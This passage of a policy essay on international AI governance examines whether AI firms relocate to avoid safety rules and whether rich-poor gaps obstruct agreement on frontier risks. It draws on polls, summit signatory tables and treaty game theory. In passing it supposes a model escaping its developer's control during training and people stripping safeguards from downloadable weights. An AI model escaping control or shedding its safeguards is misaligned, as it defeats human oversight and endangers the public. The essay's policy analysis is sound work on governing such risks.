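The largest AI investment announced for Argentina came before the proposal. In October 2025, OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data centre that could cost up to $25 billion. The letter does not commit anyone to build it. An investment law from 2024 already offered tax advantages to large projects. If the data centre goes ahead, cheap power and low taxes will explain it at least as well as exemptions from AI rules.

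El Salvador passed a law to promote AI in early 2025 and set up a national AI agency. That December, xAI agreed to provide its chatbot, Grok, to more than a million public school pupils. The deal gave xAI a customer but did not bring model development to the country. Neither El Salvador nor Argentina appears in Stanford HAI's list of places that released a notable model in 2025.

It is too early to call either policy a failure, because data centres take years to plan and build. Envisioning also questions whether a haven could keep its reputation after a serious accident involving a company it hosts. That risk may matter more to a small country, which would have few other AI companies to fall back on.

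### How far premise 4 holds

Premise 4 is true in the limited sense that rules affect where AI companies sell, test and train. The cases give much less support to the claim that companies take risky work to poorer countries to avoid safety rules:

| Activity | Did rules cause the choice? | Rules involved | Was the destination poorer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models delayed or withheld in Europe | Mostly | Data protection | Nothing moved |
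| World's iris scanning | Partly | Privacy and cryptocurrency | Often |
| Chinese driverless cars in the Gulf | Little sign of it | American security rules, indirectly | No |
| Chinese training in foreign data centres | Yes | American export controls | Sometimes |
| Palantir's headquarters | Unclear | Colorado's AI law, among others | Slightly, but still rich |

Of these companies, only World went to poorer countries and plausibly wanted to avoid rules that protect the public. Regulators in Kenya, Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand eventually stopped its iris scanning, so those countries now look less like places to escape regulation than they did in 2022.

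There is no clear case of a company moving to avoid AI safety rules, but this is weak evidence that companies would not do so. Few such rules have been enforceable for long, and the EU's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Some avoidance would also be hard to see, because a start-up that first registers in a lightly regulated country never has to relocate, and a company that quietly tests a product abroad has no reason to announce why.

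The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems will be a better test. Premise 4 will have much stronger support if developers of hiring or medical software start running their early trials in Nairobi or Jakarta instead of Paris, and keep doing so when costs are otherwise similar.

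## Do differences in development obstruct agreement on frontier risks?

Premise 5 is that gaps between richer and poorer countries make it harder to agree on frontier risks. There is little sign of this so far. The governments that have openly rejected international statements and bodies on AI are mostly rich, and rivalry between the United States and China is a bigger obstacle than anything poorer countries have done. But development level affects what governments want in return for cooperating, and it could matter a great deal for dangers that spread through downloadable models.

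### Why negotiations might fail

Suppose 100 governments are negotiating a treaty that requires safety tests of the general-purpose model underneath the medical chatbot. They might disagree about how serious the danger is compared with their other problems. They might agree about the danger but want different things in return for signing. Or they might agree on the terms and still not sign, because each expects the others to cheat.

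A country's level of development could lead its government to give frontier AI risks either higher or lower priority. A health minister whose hospitals run out of malaria drugs may have little time to consider an AI-designed virus. But that minister would also have fewer doctors and vaccines to respond to one, which is a reason to worry more than a minister in Denmark does.

The effect of development on what governments want is easier to predict. A country with no large data centres will probably ask for access to other countries' computing power, unlike a country with many.

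Development level explains only part of the distrust. Some governments would break the treaty because they have no inspectors, which is more likely in a poor country. Others would break it deliberately to get ahead in AI, which is possible only for countries with a competitive AI industry.

### How people rank the dangers

In June 2026, the British research firm Public First released a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media reports that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration, energy security or geopolitical rivalry. Job losses, misuse and loss of human control over advanced AI were among the most common fears, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

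The poll found the familiar divide in general attitudes toward AI. Americans and Canadians were the most likely, on balance, to expect AI to make society worse, while Nigerians were the most likely to expect it to make society better, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. But the finding about loss of control combines all 15 countries, so it does not show whether Nigerians fear this less than Canadians do. The poll also included no low-income countries.

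Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested what people in seven countries would give up for safety. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 people to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations, which varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international.

Overall, people chose regulations that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than ones that put innovation first. This preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It was weaker in Brazil and South Africa, modest in India, and too small to be statistically significant in China. These last four countries are all middle-income, which is some evidence that people in richer countries give safety a higher priority. However, the regulations concerned AI in workplaces, policing and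 warfare, not frontier risks in general.

People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international regulation was therefore weakest in the two countries with the most powerful AI companies, the United States, which is rich, and China, which is middle-income.

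The preference for international rules was small, about 3 percentage points across the seven countries, though it was larger for military AI. Support looks much stronger when people do not have to choose between options, as in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, where clear majorities in every country wanted international law on AI. Neither survey asked about a treaty with stated drawbacks, and people who like the idea of international safety tests might feel differently if the tests delayed a useful chatbot by a year.

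### What developing countries ask for

Developing countries' official statements put access to AI ahead of its dangers. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It argues that most developing countries cannot yet build, govern or benefit from AI, and that they risk depending on foreign systems, including some trained on their own national data. It also objects to a few large economies making the decisions.

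The Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, makes similar demands. It wants international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). In the same debate, China urged the UN's new scientific panel on AI to make capacity-building a "core issue", and Iran said developing countries must be heard.

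However, bloc membership is a poor guide to a country's income. Uruguay, which the World Bank classes as a high-income country, spoke for the Group of 77 (2026) at the Global Dialogue in Geneva that July. China negotiates alongside the group and trains some of the world's most capable models. A small country that wants computing time and a large one that wants diplomatic allies can support the same statement.

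India had a chance to put these priorities into a summit text in February 2026, when it hosted the AI Impact Summit. The summit was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's declaration covers affordable access to AI, skills, scientific research, energy efficiency and economic growth (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Its section on security recommends voluntary measures led by industry. The declaration does not mention loss of control, biological weapons or tests of frontier models.

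The signatories may still consider these dangers important. Many of them had discussed the dangers at earlier summits, and the host largely sets the agenda. In New Delhi, the governments spent most of their limited time on other subjects.

#### Trading access for safety

Differences in what countries want can make a deal possible as well as difficult. Suppose a treaty would delay new models, costing a poor country $300 million in lost growth, while the reduction in risk is worth $200 million to it. The country would be $100 million worse off and should refuse. If the treaty is worth $50 billion to rich countries, they could offer the poor country $150 million of computing time. That would leave it $50 million better off, and the rich countries would still keep nearly all their gain.

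Governments have made this kind of trade before. China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, until rich countries agreed to help pay for switching to safer substitutes. Developing countries also got extra time to comply, and every UN member has since joined.

Agreement may be harder to reach on AI than on refrigerants, because computing time might help a country make weapons and a substitute refrigerant would not. Rich countries may therefore pay for medical chatbots and training courses but refuse to share the chips or model weights that developing countries want most.

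### Who signed and who refused

The table below shows what share of UN members in each World Bank income group signed two summit texts. It uses the income groups in force in February 2026, counts Ethiopia as low-income and leaves out Venezuela, which the Bank did not classify.

| Income group | UN members | Signed in Paris, 2025 | Signed in New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 64 | 39 (61%) | 49 (77%) |
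| Upper-middle | 53 | 10 (19%) | 20 (38%) |
| Lower-middle | 49 | 6 (12%) | 17 (35%) |
| Low | 26 | 1 (4%) | 4 (15%) |

The Paris figures come from the list attached to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), and other published lists differ by a few countries. The New Delhi figures come from India's official list, which includes 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

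The table shows that poorer countries signed both texts less often. This supports premise 5 less than it first seems to, because countries that didn't sign had not necessarily refused. Poor countries have smaller diplomatic services, and a government that sent nobody to the summit had little opportunity to sign. The EU's 27 members, all of them high-income, also signed both texts as a bloc. Without them, the high-income share falls to 32 percent in Paris and 59 percent in New Delhi.

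Both texts also called for more of what poorer countries want. Opposition to cheaper access to AI is therefore unlikely to explain why Malawi stayed away from New Delhi.

#### Refusals by rich countries

The best-known refusals to sign in Paris came from two rich countries, the United States and Britain, while China, India, Brazil and Kenya all signed. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported that the United States gave no immediate reason and that a British spokesperson said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. According to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, the British government also complained that the text offered too little of practical use on global governance.

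A year later, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 experts will publish a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American representative called the panel and the related Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations.

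Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel and objected only to the Russian-nominated expert. Inquirer reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia, China and many developing countries. At most 63 of the 117 votes in favour could have come from high-income countries, so at least 54 came from poorer ones.

Attendance at the Global Dialogue was broader still, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Only 64 UN members are high-income, so most of these delegations must have come from poorer countries. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the meeting, and the recurring themes in their summary included gaps in access, weak infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children.

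#### The Council of Europe's treaty

None of these texts or bodies binds anyone. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The first signatories included the United States, Britain, the EU and Israel, all rich, and the upper-middle-income countries Georgia and Moldova. Eleven non-member countries, including Japan, Mexico and Peru, helped negotiate it, but no low-income country did.

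The treaty is weak evidence about premise 5, because most poor countries had no part in writing it. It also concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. A country could comply fully without testing whether any model can help someone make biological weapons.

American policy over this period shows that national income may explain little. The United States was rich throughout, yet it signed the Council of Europe's treaty in September 2024, refused to sign in Paris five months later, voted against the UN panel in February 2026 and endorsed the New Delhi Declaration the same month. A new president took office between the first two decisions, and the New Delhi text contained nothing that would limit American companies.

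The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 is the best evidence that countries at different levels of development can agree about frontier risks. It warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and the 28 countries that endorsed it included the United States, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. But Britain chose which countries to invite. The declaration also imposed no obligations, so endorsing it was much easier than agreeing to let foreign inspectors into data centres would be.

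### Rivalry between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI's dangers directly. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while the Chinese account stressed keeping AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

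The September talks produced a way to communicate, but it is hard to tell what the November talks added. Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement included this agreement. In the same month, an American rule took effect that limits Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

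The two governments could agree about the danger and still be unable to limit it. In this invented example, each country decides whether to limit the training of frontier models. The numbers show how much one country gains or loses, depending on what the other does:

| | The other country limits training | The other country races ahead |
|---|---|---|
| This country limits training | +10 | −20 |
| This country races ahead | +5 | −5 |

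Both countries do best if both limit training. But a country that expects the other to cheat should race, because losing 5 is better than losing 20. If p is the chance that the other country keeps its promise, limiting training is the better choice when:

10p − 20(1 − p) > 5p − 5(1 − p)

Restraint is the better choice only if p, the probability that the rival will also hold back, is above 75 percent. A country that puts this probability at 70 percent will race, even though it would prefer that neither country did. The calculation does not include national income.

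Inspections could raise p by making cheating easier to detect. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose banning dangerous AI research and verifying compliance in several ways. They believe the plan would be technically sufficient today, but acknowledge that there is no political will for it and that better training methods could make it less effective.

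People in other countries do not have much confidence in the United States or China to regulate AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, cited by Stanford HAI, a median of 37 percent trusted the United States to do so effectively, compared with 27 percent for China and 53 percent for the EU. These figures are only indirect evidence about compliance, because people may distrust a government's competence or priorities without expecting it to break a treaty.

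In 11 of the 15 countries in the Public First poll, a clear majority believed that China was ahead of the United States in AI. But The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that people trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese and then American ones. More than three-quarters wanted their data to stay in their own country, and the article describes no clear divide between rich and poor countries on this.

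China's income per person is roughly a third of America's after adjusting for local prices, but closing that gap would probably not help the two rivals agree on frontier risks. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so its economy would then be about four times as large, which would be unlikely to reassure American politicians.

### How many countries have to agree

The number of countries a treaty needs depends on when the danger arises. If it arises during training, for example because a model escapes its developer's control before release, only countries that can host such training need to take part.

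Few of these exist at present. In Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power and China about 15 percent. The differences are large even within this small group. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

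A treaty on training could therefore start with the United States and China. It would also need to cover the countries where American and Chinese companies rent or build data centres, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Uganda's signature would be welcome but would have little effect on the risk.

An agreement on frontier risks will need more governments if training becomes cheaper. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today and better methods halve that number every year. After five years, a developer would need only about 300 chips, which many universities and companies could afford. A treaty that two governments could enforce in 2026 might need dozens of governments to enforce it by 2031.

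If the danger comes from weights that anyone can download, nearly every country matters at once. Someone in any of them could remove a model's safeguards and use it for a cyberattack abroad. For illustration, suppose that each of the 193 UN members has a 99 percent chance of preventing this, independently of the others. The chance that all of them succeed is:

0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 14%

If only two countries have to succeed and each has a 90 percent chance, there is an 81 percent chance that both will. A treaty between two fairly unreliable governments can therefore work better than one among 193 very reliable ones. This comparison is simplified because a country that fails may not contain anyone who wants to cause harm, and most attackers will not succeed.

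Development level matters more here than elsewhere in premise 5, because poor countries have fewer police and laboratory inspectors. Their governments might sign a treaty and still be unable to carry it out.

The few countries that train the best models could avoid much of this problem by agreeing not to publish the weights of dangerous ones. But of all safety measures, this one conflicts most directly with what poorer countries want. The New Delhi Declaration praises open-source applications as a way to spread AI, and a hospital that cannot afford a subscription may depend on a free model. Chinese companies, which publish the best downloadable models, would have an interest in supporting the poorer countries' position.

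A limit that applied only to the most dangerous models would reduce the conflict, since a hospital chatbot does not need expert knowledge of viruses or hacking. But governments would have to agree on which models are too dangerous, and countries without AI developers would have to trust the judgement of countries that have them. A developing country that already suspects a few large economies of making all the decisions may see the limit as a way to protect those economies' companies from competition.

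### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose a way to make broad agreement enforceable. An international organisation would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and check whether each country's government enforced them, rather than inspecting every company itself. A country that passed would receive a certificate.

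Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to seek the certificate. Members would ban imports that use AI from uncertified countries, whether in the product itself or anywhere in its supply chain. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The proposal is partly modeled on civil aviation, where an international body audits governments' safety oversight and a country can ban airlines based in countries with poor oversight.

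If the medical chatbot's developer moved to an uncertified country to avoid tests, it could no longer sell the chatbot in any member country. This works like a sales-based rule but covers all members at once, so the host country would gain little from weak rules. A country that stays out also loses more as more countries join.

Poorer countries could find the scheme expensive. If an adequate AI regulator costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2 percent of national income in a $10 billion economy and 0.0005 percent in a $4 trillion one. The poorer country would pay 400 times as large a share of its income, perhaps without having any company that trains frontier models. If the country failed the inspection, a clothing exporter there could lose foreign customers for designing shirts with uncertified software.

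A poorer country's government would have to accept standards that richer countries probably wrote. This could turn a disagreement about frontier models into a dispute about trade and fairness, creating the obstacle described in premise 5.

Some of the burden is avoidable. The organisation could give an automatic certificate to countries with no large data centres or developers if they agreed to report any plans to build them. Members could also pay for inspectors, as rich countries paid for substitutes under the Montreal Protocol. These changes would leave the strictest duties on the countries where most training takes place.

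Another way to reduce the burden, proposed by Marwala of United Nations University, is for governments to recognise one another's safety certificates and base their laws on shared technical standards. A country with few regulators would then not need to build a complex system of its own. Developers would carry "governance passports", records showing auditors how a model had been trained and tested. A ministry in Kampala, for example, could accept a test from Seoul instead of repeating it.

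Mutual recognition is cheaper, but it requires trust that governments often lack. Uganda's government would need to believe that South Korean officials had done the test properly, and that the standard dealt with problems in Uganda as well as South Korea. Marwala warns that technical bodies without broad membership may serve only a few countries' priorities. A seat on those bodies is therefore one of the easier things for rich countries to offer in return for cooperation.

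Certification would not solve the problem between the United States and China. The proposal covers only civilian AI, and neither country could cut off trade with the other without great harm to itself. The threat of losing trade would frighten a small exporter but might not change either country's policy.

### What premise 5 gets right

Premise 5 is mostly wrong about negotiations so far. Poorer countries have supported international work on AI more consistently than the United States has, and the hardest disagreement is between two powers that both want to lead. There is no known case of a poor country blocking an agreement on frontier risks because its people were hopeful about AI.

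This record is a weak test because governments have hardly tried to negotiate binding limits on frontier models, so poorer countries have not yet had to choose between safety and access. If a future treaty restricted downloadable models, many poorer countries would have good reasons to object, whether or not their people were optimistic about AI.

The argument that differences in development are an obstacle is stronger for enforcement than for agreement. Two governments could probably control the largest training runs without much help from poorer countries, but they cannot police the use of a published model in Lagos or Dhaka unless the local governments want to cooperate and have the money to do it.
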